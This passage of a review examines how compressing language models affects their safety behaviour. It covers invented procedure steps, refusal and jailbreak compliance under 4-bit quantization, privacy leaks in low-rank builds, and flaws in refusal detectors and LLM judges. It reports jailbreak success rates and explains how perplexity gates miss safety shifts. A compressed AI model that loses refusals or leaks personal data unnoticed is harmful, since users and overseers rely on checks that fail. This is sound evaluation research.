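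Some evidence supports a very strict limit on KL divergence. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested kept its original accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01. But that experiment varied the amount of noise, and Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the invented steps to errors that don't resemble noise.

### The proposed cause: structured error

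The proposed explanation is that compression errors cause this kind of harm when they are both structured, or *coherent*, and large enough. Low-rank compression removes whole directions from a table of weights, so it affects every input that relies on those directions in the same way. Magnitude pruning makes many small, less coordinated changes.

The screen they propose scores each build on two quantities, the *coherent fraction* of its error and its *error rate*. Two standard matrix formulas illustrate the idea, although the study's own scores need not follow them exactly. If W is the original table of weights and E is the change that compression makes to it, then

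relative size = ‖E‖² / ‖W‖²

concentration = (the part of ‖E‖² in the error's few strongest directions) / ‖E‖²

Suppose a layer with 100 inputs could have either of two errors. Error A has a strength of 1 in a single direction, and error B has a strength of 0.1 in each of 100 directions. Both have ‖E‖² = 1, and on random inputs with unit variance, each changes the layer's output by an average squared amount of 1. But on an input of typical length that lies entirely along A's direction, A's squared error is 100 and B's is still 1. A check that averages over random inputs gives the same result for both errors, even if a task depends on A's direction.

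This fits one of Kennedy and Kennedy's main results, that the same compressed weights that did better in a paired test of output similarity failed the step test. The result shows that the similarity check did not detect the problem. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because low-rank compression and pruning differ in more than the structure of their errors.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested more directly whether the structure of the error matters. They rounded a model's activations to a few bits, then either replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size or kept the size of each error and randomised its sign. The real error did far more damage than either substitute to tasks such as recalling a value paired with a key earlier in the prompt, because rounding had set many small values to zero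 and so deleted part of the signal. Listing the steps of a procedure also depends on recalling the prompt, so structured error might harm it in the same way.

But structured error sometimes does less harm than noise of the same size. In Llama-3.2-3B, where a mathematical rotation had spread out the extreme values before rounding, such noise gave the same perplexity as the real rounding error but reduced accuracy on trivia questions by 3.1 times as much. The kind of error that does the most harm seems to depend on the ability being tested.

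### The screen and its thresholds

The screen needs only the weights before and after compression, so a team could run it without prompts. It flags builds whose error is both coherent and large, using the same two thresholds for all three model families. Among the study's six builds, it flagged the ones that failed.

Kennedy and Kennedy fitted the thresholds to those six builds, so the result shows that the scores can describe the failures but not that they can predict new ones. If three of six builds fail and two scores are unrelated to failure, some pair of minimum values will still separate the failures perfectly about one time in seven. Registering the step test in advance does not help, because it fixes how the researchers count invented steps but leaves them free to adjust the screen's thresholds.

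Low-rank compression produces structured error by design, so a high coherent fraction may indicate little more than which compression method was used. A team usually knows the method already, so it could follow a simpler rule and run the step test on every low-rank build. The screen would be more useful if it could tell harmful low-rank builds from harmless ones in models that weren't used to set the thresholds.

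### Is an invented step a safety failure?

An invented step is primarily a failure to report a document accurately. It becomes dangerous if it is harmful and software or a person carries it out. The test counts invented steps regardless of their consequences, so "thank the customer" and "delete the customer's account" would each add one. An average of 1.73 extra steps per query is a serious defect in an agent that is supposed to follow instructions exactly, but it does not show how often the agent would cause harm or whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

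Counting added steps also misses other errors in a procedure. For example, a model that left out "disconnect the power" could get someone hurt without adding any steps. *StepBench* (2026) tests models on real-world procedures in several other ways, including whether they can find a missing step, spot a wrong one and restore the right order.

Evidence that low-rank compression affects a more familiar kind of safety comes from Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*. They gave LLaMA-2 13B personal details, such as phone numbers, and then asked for them. The original disclosed the details in 5.7 percent of direct queries, while six low-rank builds did so in 26 to 57 percent. Asante and colleagues suggest that truncation weakens the model's refusals. If a refusal signal has strength λₖ in direction k, and compression keeps only the first r directions, the lost part has a squared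 size of

Σ λₖ², summed over k > r

Lost refusals may well cause leaks in some models, but they cannot explain most of the leaks here. The original model refused only 2.4 percent of those queries, so losing every refusal could have added at most 2.4 percentage points. The compression was much heavier than in the Mistral build, and the experiment did not test whether a perplexity limit would have rejected the builds.

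### Larger models and other methods

Kennedy and Kennedy's three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and studies of larger models have mostly covered other kinds of compression. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested quantized and pruned models on agent tasks. On two sets of tasks that needed complex reasoning, 4-bit quantization reduced Qwen2.5-3B's performance by up to half, while Qwen2.5-32B maintained its performance. Larger models may therefore have more spare capacity, but that experiment did not include low-rank compression.

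*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested quantization and pruning in models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Compression usually reduced the models' ability to satisfy every instruction in a prompt at once more than their ability to follow individual instructions. An agent working through a long procedure has to satisfy all of its instructions, so using a large model may not be enough to protect it.

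The magnitude-pruned model invented no steps in Kennedy and Kennedy's test, but that result may not carry over to other settings either. When Dong and colleagues asked models, including Mistral-7B, to break tasks into workflows, most compression methods reduced performance by no more than 5 percent, and only magnitude pruning did significant damage. Dong and colleagues used standard compression settings and did not match the compressed models for perplexity, so their pruning may have been more severe than Kennedy and Kennedy's.

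## Likelihood and refusal under rounding errors of equal size

Kennedy and Kennedy attributed the invented steps to the structure of the compression error, but the methods they compared also differ in other ways. A stricter test keeps the size of the error fixed and changes only its pattern. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Kaya ran such a test on refusal in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

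Earlier studies disagree about how quantization affects refusal. Kadadekar (2026) found builds that had lost up to 68 points of refusal. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. In SmolLM3-3B, which initially had the weakest safeguards, the attack success rate nearly doubled, from 18.5 to 36 percent.

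Kaya considers two explanations. Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding may push a given model in the same direction, but that direction may differ between models, so studies disagree because they test different models. Alternatively, the direction may depend on the exact pattern of the rounding error, in which case two 4-bit builds of one model could behave differently.

### The paired design

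Kaya gave each build and its original the same prompts. The main builds all ran in mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, so the differences cannot come from a change of software, as they might in Kadadekar's experiment. The models always output their most likely next token. When Kaya reran 100 prompts on the unmodified weights of two models, every reply matched the one from the first run.

The experiment has two settings. In the *forced start*, a model receives one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it must continue. This measures how easily the model stops refusing once its reply has begun to comply. In the *free start*, a model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and begins the reply itself. Qwen2.5-14B then judges whether the reply provides at least part of what the prompt asked for.

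Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. Dated entries recording this are in a private code repository, which is available on request but harder for outsiders to check than a public registry.

The quality metric is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is the quantity inside the exponential in the formula for perplexity. Its unit is the nat. A rise converts directly into a perplexity ratio on the same text:

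perplexity ratio = exp(rise in negative log-likelihood)

A rise of 0.005 nats gives a ratio of 1.005, and a rise of 0.144 gives 1.15. The test text is the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts.

### Label churn, net shift and the 8-bit control

Before testing 4-bit builds, Kaya measured how much the labels change when nothing important should have changed. An 8-bit build suits this because its likelihood stays within 0.002 nats of the original's. The table gives the forced-start results.

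| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Label churn | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 |

The 8-bit builds reworded most replies and changed up to a tenth of the labels, but none of the net shifts is statistically significant. Kaya attributes the label changes to many forced-start replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny error can change one early token, and the rest of the reply may then comply or refuse. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in their bias tests, where uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

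A changed label on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantization has altered a model's safety. The next table shows how churn and net shift differ in three of Kaya's 4-bit comparisons. Both are counted in prompts, and a positive net shift means more compliance.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both builds comply | 68 | 120 | 126 |
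| Only the original complies | 33 | 52 | 54 |
| Only the 4-bit build complies | 68 | 52 | 13 |
| Neither complies | 393 | 338 | 207 |
| **Label churn** | 18.0% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| **Net shift** | +6.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |

If b is the number of prompts on which only the original complies, c the number on which only the new build does, and N the total, then

label churn = (b + c) / N

net shift = (c − b) / N

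For Qwen2.5-3B, churn is 101/562 and the net shift is 35/562. Churn is nearly the same in all three columns, although the rate rises in one, stays the same in another and falls in the third. The significance test uses only the changed labels. If quantization had no effect on the rate, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and 67 changes would split as unevenly as 54 to 13 only about once in two million trials.

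Quality metrics can hide the changes that compression makes to a model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* points out that perplexity, for example, depends only on the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 give the same perplexity as two with 1/4 each, so compression could change both probabilities without changing the score.

Teams that serve models on other software may need a second control, because the original model may not give the same answers each time. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose among fixed options. With precision unchanged, restarting the server, switching programs or changing how the software groups requests altered up to 0.92 percent of 2,400 decisions. Four-bit builds altered 3.5 to 5.8 percent.

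Random sampling, which most deployed chat models use, causes far more disagreement between runs. When Kaya turned it on, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9 percent of forced-start prompts. A run of the original and one of the 4-bit build disagreed only slightly more often, on 19.4 percent.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table gives the net shift in compliance, in percentage points, for each 4-bit build, based on the judge's labels. Only Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift and Llama-3.2-3B's free-start shift are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

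| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

The original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0 percent of requests when its reply had already been started, and the 4-bit build did so on 24.2 percent. Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written them. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points by these labels, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

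The hand labels are good evidence of the direction of the shift but much weaker evidence of its size. Among the 101 pairs in which the judge had labelled the two replies differently, Kaya found only the 4-bit model's reply harmful in 34 and only the original model's in 9. Those pairs contribute about 4.4 points to the estimate. The other 15 points come from 50 randomly chosen pairs in which the judge had seen no difference. Some of these pairs each represent almost 16 prompts, so a single label can move the estimate by 2.8 points. One person did all the labelling, so it is not known how often a second reader would have agreed. Most of Qwen2.5-3B's replies also hit the 128-token limit, and Kaya was more likely than the judge to count a reply as harmful if it broke off just as it began to comply.

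In an ordinary refusal test, without a forced opening, compliance with the same requests rose from 1.6 to 4.3 percent. This 2.7-point loss of refusal differs from both figures above. It is statistically significant, but far below the 10 points that define a hidden-danger build.

Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way, complying with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. Kaya had first noticed the effect on an earlier set of 200 prompts, where Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's rose by 10.0 points. Both effects shrank on the new prompts, as usually happens when a researcher follows up the largest early results, and only Llama-3.2-3B's replicated.

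The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it was no better at recognising harm. It refused 15.2 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5 percent, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The style of the prompt seems to have triggered the extra refusals. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, and it rests on only 22 changed labels, 17 of them towards refusal.

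The shift also depends on how the reply begins. When Kaya made the replies to the same jailbreak prompts start with a stock compliant opening, Llama-3.2-3B's drop shrank to 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A team that tested only one setting would have found a change in one model and missed it in the other.

### Mirrored, shuffled, random and scaled errors

Kaya took the rounding error, the change that 4-bit rounding makes to each weight, and added altered versions of it to the original weights. Suppose rounding changes four weights by +3, −1, +2 and −4 thousandths. The *mirrored* error flips each sign, giving −3, +1, −2 and +4. A *shuffled* error has the same four numbers in another order, such as −4, +3, −1 and +2. A *random* error has new numbers, scaled so that their squares also add up to 30. A *scaled* error is the rounding error multiplied by a half or by two.

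*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used errors of matched size to study general performance. In BLOOM models, artificial errors did about as much damage as rounding, and in LLaMA models they did more. Errors concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance, while errors proportional to each value did the least harm.

Kaya's results for refusal are below, as net shifts in compliance.

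| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

In both models, the estimated shift under the mirrored error has the opposite sign to the shift under the real error, although neither mirrored result is significant by itself. If each model simply leaned one way under any error, both errors would shift it in the same direction. The average of the real and mirrored shifts gives the part that does not depend on the sign of the error. For Llama-3.2-3B it is (−10.3 + 3.7)/2, or −3.3 points, so up to a third of its shift could still be a general lean towards refusal.

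The six shuffled and random errors average +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. But in Llama-3.2-3B the three shuffled errors alone average −4.8, nearly half the real shift. Something that shuffling preserves, such as the mix of large and small errors within each group of weights, may explain part of the effect.

When the rounding error is scaled, the shift in compliance grows steadily with the size of the error in both models. For each added unit of error, where one unit is the size of the real rounding error, compliance rises by about 4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and falls by about 7.2 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Chance differences between replies would be unlikely to produce such regular changes.

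The evidence suggests that both shifts depend on the particular pattern of error in these builds. It does not show that rounding affects refusal more than random errors of the same size usually do, so Kaya's term "rounding-specific" is too broad. The real error shifted each model more than any of the six substitutes did, but Kaya ran all six only in the two cases that had already shown a large shift. In Qwen3-4B's forced start, where the real build showed no significant shift, four substitutes (one mirrored, two shuffled and one random) each changed compliance by at most 1.1 points. Kaya's confidence intervals account for variation between prompts but not between errors, which six examples measure only roughly.

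An experiment with a harmless behaviour supports the same conclusion. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from a panda-loving copy of the model. They measured the preference as the gap in panda answers between this model and one trained on neutral sequences. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed it. At 4 bits, one rounding method raised it to about 1.3 times its original strength and another cut it to 0.3 times, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only 4 percent.

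Shuffling the first method's errors left the behaviour at between 0.2 and 1.6 times its original strength, and the results of both real methods fell within that range. A preference that Masud and Shefa had taught openly, with text about pandas, varied much less. Some kinds of training may therefore leave a behaviour more sensitive to rounding, but the openly taught models had also trained for far fewer steps, and Masud and Shefa could not separate the two possible causes.

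### What likelihood missed

If likelihood could replace a refusal test, builds that lost more likelihood should show larger changes in behaviour. The table compares formats, with losses in nats per token. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format.

| Format | Qwen2.5-3B: likelihood loss | Forced-start shift | Llama-3.2-3B: likelihood loss | Free-start shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
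| AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| Default 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 reduced likelihood the most but left forced-start behaviour unchanged. In Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ and the default format use the same number of bits and reduced likelihood by almost the same amount, but their shifts in this behaviour differ by 11 points. Likelihood tracked the shift well when Kaya scaled a single error up and down, but failed to track it when the pattern of the error changed.

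Llama-3.2-3B's half-size rounding error is the hardest case for a likelihood check to catch. It raised loss by only 0.005 nats per token, a perplexity ratio of 1.005, which practically any quality gate would accept, yet compliance fell by 5.8 points. No quantization method produces exactly this build, so the result shows that a likelihood check can miss such a change, but not how often it would do so with real builds.

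Some simple calculus may explain why small errors escape. A model gives its own kind of text close to the highest likelihood it can, and near an optimum the cost of a small change grows with its square. A refusal rate has no optimum at the original weights, so it can change in direct proportion. If a is the size of the error relative to real rounding, and k and s are constants for the model and the pattern, then

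likelihood loss ≈ k · a²

net shift ≈ s · a

Halving the rounding error should halve the shift and quarter the loss. In Qwen2.5-3B, the loss fell from 0.144 to 0.033 nats, close to a quarter of its original value. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fell to about an eighth, so the rule is approximate.

These results are evidence against using likelihood to measure whether behaviour has changed, but weaker evidence that a strict quality gate would let a more dangerous model through. A 5 percent rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.049 nats. On Kaya's test text, a gate with that limit would reject both of the Qwen2.5-3B builds in the table that became more compliant, along with the harmless MXFP4 one. It would accept the default Llama-3.2-3B build, which shifted 10 points towards refusal. The looser 15 percent limit from the study of invented steps would accept Qwen2.5-3B's AWQ build and a mixed 4-bit and 6-bit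 version that complied 8.0 points more often than the original.

The model's internal activity was not a reliable substitute either. Kaya measured how far each build moved along the refusal direction. The default 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved towards compliance, consistent with its behaviour, but so did MXFP4 and one of the random errors, neither of which made the model significantly more compliant. The correlation with behaviour was −0.44, which was not significant with only 15 builds.

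### The missing task benchmark

Kaya's registered plan named MMLU as the quality metric, but the study used likelihood instead and ran no task benchmark, so it cannot show whether accuracy on MMLU or ARC would have detected the shifts. The likelihood test may also give different results from perplexity on ordinary text, because it scores each build on the original model's own replies, which favours the original.

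*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared rounding with random errors of equal size on 1,200 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a text. 4-bit rounding lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 14 points, and two random errors lowered it by 11 and 16. The model's preference for particular answer letters varied much more. This preference is scored 0 if the model chooses A, B, C and D equally often and 0.75 if it always chooses the same letter. The score was 0.15 for the original model, 0.53 after rounding, and 0.15 and 0.37 after the two random errors.

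Accuracy in this model seems to depend mostly on the size of the rounding error, while a bias in how it answers seems to depend on the error's pattern as well. If refusal behaves like the bias, an ARC score would not reflect the shifts that Kaya found. Two random errors in a model with 0.6 billion parameters are too few to establish that, and Khan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

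## Errors in the safety test itself

One of Kaya's shifts towards compliance measured 6.2 points with a judge's labels and 19.4 with hand labels, so the apparent size of a safety change can depend heavily on who or what labels the replies. Faulty labelling can also make it look as if safety changed when it didn't. If compression alters the wording of a model's refusals and the test detects only the old wording, the measured refusal rate falls while quality stays level, and the model appears to have a safety problem that the quality measures missed.

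In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an apparent drop in refusals that was mostly an error in the test. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, and dropped about 70 percent of the attention cache before the model replied. The refusal rate measured by stock phrases fell from 98.0 to 80.5 percent, while accuracy on 100 MMLU maths questions stayed at 50 percent. But the refusal rate measured by a trained classifier was 99.0 percent with the full cache and 99.5 percent with the reduced one. A person read the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies declined to help without using a stock phrase.

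The false alarm disappeared when the researchers left out the filler or used a compression method that keeps the cache entries receiving the most attention. The false alarm grew to 57 points in a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, while the classifier's score stayed at 100 percent. On a different set of harmful requests, both measures fell by 4.5 points, so some of that loss was probably real.

### How a detector's error becomes an apparent effect

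Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out when this can happen. A refusal detector has a *sensitivity* s, the share of real refusals that it recognises, and a *specificity* c, the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If the true refusal rate is π, the measured rate is

m = s·π + (1 − c)(1 − π)

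The first part counts the refusals that the detector finds, and the second counts the replies that it mistakes for refusals. Write this once for the original model (subscript 0) and once for the compressed build (subscript 1), and subtract. Then add and subtract s₀π₁ + (1 − c₀)(1 − π₁), which is what the detector would report for the new build if its error rates had not changed. The result is

m₁ − m₀ = (s₀ + c₀ − 1)(π₁ − π₀) + (s₁ − s₀)π₁ − (c₁ − c₀)(1 − π₁)

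The first term is the true change multiplied by a factor that lies between 0 and 1 for any detector better than chance. The remaining terms are zero when the detector's error rates are the same in both builds, so errors can then shrink a real change but not create or reverse one. Error rates that differ between the builds can make a change appear where there is none, or reverse the direction of a real one.

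Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests both before and after compression, and the refusal detector never counts another reply as a refusal. If the detector's sensitivity, the share of refusals it detects, falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the measured refusal rate falls from 72 to 56 percent even though the model's behaviour has not changed. The reverse error is more dangerous because it hides a real decline. If the true refusal rate falls from 80 to 60 percent while sensitivity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the measured rate is 48 percent both times.

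### Keyword lists against human labels

Abbas and colleagues looked for errors in the safety test in eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They compared each 16-bit original with a 4-bit NF4 build and an 8-bit LLM.int8() build. LLM.int8() rounds the weights and most of the numbers the model computes as it runs. All the builds were given the 520 AdvBench requests.

The original detector searched the first 200 characters of a reply for 30 stock phrases. Two annotators labelled 90 of the AdvBench replies without knowing which model or precision had produced them, and the detector had found only 33 percent of the refusals in this sample. That figure overstates the problem because the researchers had deliberately included 20 replies that showed two known faults in the detector. One family of models wrote words such as "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the phrase list did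 not contain, and some refusals began after the 200th character. The detector found 60 percent of the refusals among the other replies. Correcting both faults raised its sensitivity on the whole sample to 80 percent. The safety classifier WildGuard, which the researchers used as a second judge, found 95 percent.

A longer list of phrases would not remove the remaining errors, because refusal depends on what help a reply provides. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as compliance if it apologises and then gives substantial help, and as refusal if it begins "Sure" but contains nothing useful. A phrase list can misclassify both kinds of reply. *SORRY-Bench* also counts gibberish as refusal, as Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's judging rules did.

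To estimate the true effect of quantization, Abbas and colleagues sorted all 12,480 AdvBench replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected keywords marked them as refusals and whether Llama Guard, a small classifier, marked them as harmful. They used the human labels to calculate the shares of real refusals and harmful replies in each group, then weighted those shares by the group's size at each precision.

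| Average over eight models | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected keywords | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, adjusted to human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, adjusted to human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

Keyword refusal fell by 4.7 points, and the researchers emphasise that harmful compliance rose by only about half to two-thirds as much. The higher fraction comes from using WildGuard instead of Llama Guard to form the groups, which gives a rise of 3.0 points. But the detector's errors explain only part of the gap, because the two measures also count different things. Of the 4.7 points, about 2.6 became harmful replies, 1.0 became replies that neither refused nor did harm, and only 1.1, about a quarter of the measured loss, were refusals that the keywords missed.

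Most of the loss in refusals therefore seems to be real. WildGuard and the corrected keywords showed the same direction of change in all eight models, and refusal in SmolLM2-1.7B fell by 18.5 points as measured by keywords. The average drop is much smaller, partly because three of the models refused fewer than 15 percent of the requests to begin with, so they had few refusals to lose.

### How far to trust the human labels

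The two annotators often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Abbas and colleagues report 0.380 for their four categories and 0.425 for the simpler question of whether a reply was a refusal. If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, 0.425 means that the annotators agreed on about 71 percent of replies. They settled on final labels afterwards, but those labels are a shaky standard for a detector that appears to be right about 80 percent of the time.

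The researchers favoured replies that the automatic methods had labelled differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 between a person and a Claude judge on refusal. Kappa also depends on how varied the labels are. Chen and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 28 of 30 replies, but their kappa was only 0.634 because nearly all the replies were refusals, which raised chance agreement to about 82 percent.

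A more serious weakness is the assumption that the share of replies humans label harmful within each group is the same at 16 and 4 bits. The study set out to measure whether the error changes with precision, but this assumption rules out any change within a group. If the share in every group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The 51 labelled replies from those two precisions are consistent with a difference anywhere from −23 to +31 points. The researchers acknowledge that the published 95 percent interval for the rise, 1.7 to 3.5 points, is narrow only because of this assumption.

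The 64-token limit on replies is less of a concern. It might have cut replies off before any harmful content appeared, but raising it to 256 tokens in two models changed at most three keyword labels per build. The results may not carry over to larger models or to GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF, which the study did not test.

### When a second judge helps

A second judge is most useful when its errors have different causes from the first judge's. Chen and colleagues used a phrase list, which checks wording, and a trained classifier, which responds to content, and had an annotator read only the replies on which the two disagreed. This check could not catch replies that both methods misclassified.

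Two language models used as judges may make the same mistake. For example, both may count a reply as a refusal because it includes a disclaimer, even though it then gives the harmful instructions. Kadadekar's second judge agreed with the first on about 90 percent of replies, which limits how many errors only one judge could have made, but not how many both could have made.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much common errors reduce the value of extra judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

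k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two judges with that correlation are worth 1.4. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item, and when they were unanimous they were right only 91 percent of the time. The task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who sometimes disagreed. Judges of refusal may therefore share more or fewer errors than this.

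Choosing a judge from another developer should reduce shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. Using more accurate judges may therefore make their errors less independent.

If a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels, it can rearrange the formula for the measured rate to recover the true one:

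π = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example above, dividing the compressed build's measured rate of 56 percent by its sensitivity of 0.7 gives the true rate of 80 percent. But if the team labelled only the original's replies and reused the original's sensitivity of 0.9, it would get 62 percent for the compressed build. The correction would then make the comparison worse, increasing the false loss from 16 to 18 points.

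Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure with real judges. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw labels made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models increased the false deficit to 33 points. A judge's error rates probably differ more between two unrelated models than between a model and its compressed copy, but only labelled replies from both builds can establish that. Correction also fails if the judge finds no defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported none in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23, and the correction formula recovered none.

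### One build, several accuracy scores

Quality metrics also have measurement problems. Abbas and colleagues scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. *Cloze* scoring, described earlier for ARC-Easy, does not show the model the other options. *Lettered* scoring, used in MMLU, lists the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to their letters. The table shows how 4-bit quantization changed SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, where the model must choose between a correct answer and a made-up one.

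| Scoring method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged over tokens | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed over tokens | +0.8 |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

A quality gate that allows a 2-point fall would accept this build under cloze scoring and reject it under lettered scoring.

Across 64 comparisons, covering HaluEval, ARC-Easy and two kinds of BBQ question, the changes measured with cloze scoring and those measured with lettered scoring had a correlation of only 0.10. Sampling noise would keep the correlation below 1 even if both methods measured the same thing. To estimate how far below, the researchers repeatedly split the questions in half and correlated the changes in the two halves. This gave reliabilities of 0.70 for cloze and 0.84 for lettered scoring, so the highest correlation to expect is √(0.70 × 0.84), or about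 0.77, and noise cannot explain most of the disagreement.

Lettered and cloze scores disagree partly because some small models choose answers by their position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5 percent on HaluEval when the correct answer came first and 0.5 percent when it came last. Quantization to 4 bits significantly changed how often the models chose the first option in all eight cases, raising it in five and lowering it in three, much as rounding changed the letter preferences of Qwen3-0.6B in Khan and colleagues' work. Position doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the correlation with cloze scoring was still only 0.13 when Abbas and colleagues averaged the lettered scores over every rotation of the options.

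The format also affects measures of bias. On ambiguous BBQ questions, where "unknown" is correct, the 16-bit Llama-3.2-1B chose it 0.6 percent of the time under cloze scoring and 47.8 percent under lettered scoring. Larger models usually handle lettered options better, so the two methods may agree more closely for them.

### Answers that depend on the batch

Software often processes several prompts together in a *batch*. Abbas and colleagues found that some 8-bit models' answers depended on which other prompts were in the batch. Across six models, rearranging the batches changed 0.8 to 6.4 percent of the 8-bit versions' answers on HaluEval, but at most 0.6 percent of the original models' answers. In two of the six, rearranging changed more answers than quantization did. Repeating the same arrangement changed none, so a team that reran its test with the same batches would not notice the problem.

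Batching slightly alters the arithmetic even at 16 bits, and rounding the model's intermediate numbers to 8 bits can turn those differences into different answers. Keeping these numbers at 16 bits removed the extra sensitivity. Models quantized with NF4, which rounds only the weights, gave answers about as stable as the original models' answers.

Batching affected individual refusals much more than the overall refusal rate. Shuffling the prompts changed the refusal label on 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's 520 replies at 8 bits, compared with one at 16 bits. The 8-bit build still refused more often than the original in both orders, by 9.2 and 10.0 percentage points. A count of changed labels on such a build therefore includes changes caused by batching, even if the net shift is reliable.

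Labelling errors can also look like batch effects. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, examined 63 replies whose labels seemed to change with the batch. A reviewer found that behaviour had changed in only 17, and the rest were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals. In a later run of 55 suspect prompts, 22 labels changed under vLLM's standard settings, and none changed with an option that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch.

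## Models changed by further training

Unlike compression, which rarely aims to raise benchmark scores, further training adjusts a model's weights to improve on some objective, and a team may later judge the model by that same objective. Its score will then usually rise whether or not the model stays safe.

### Reasoning models that reason more briefly

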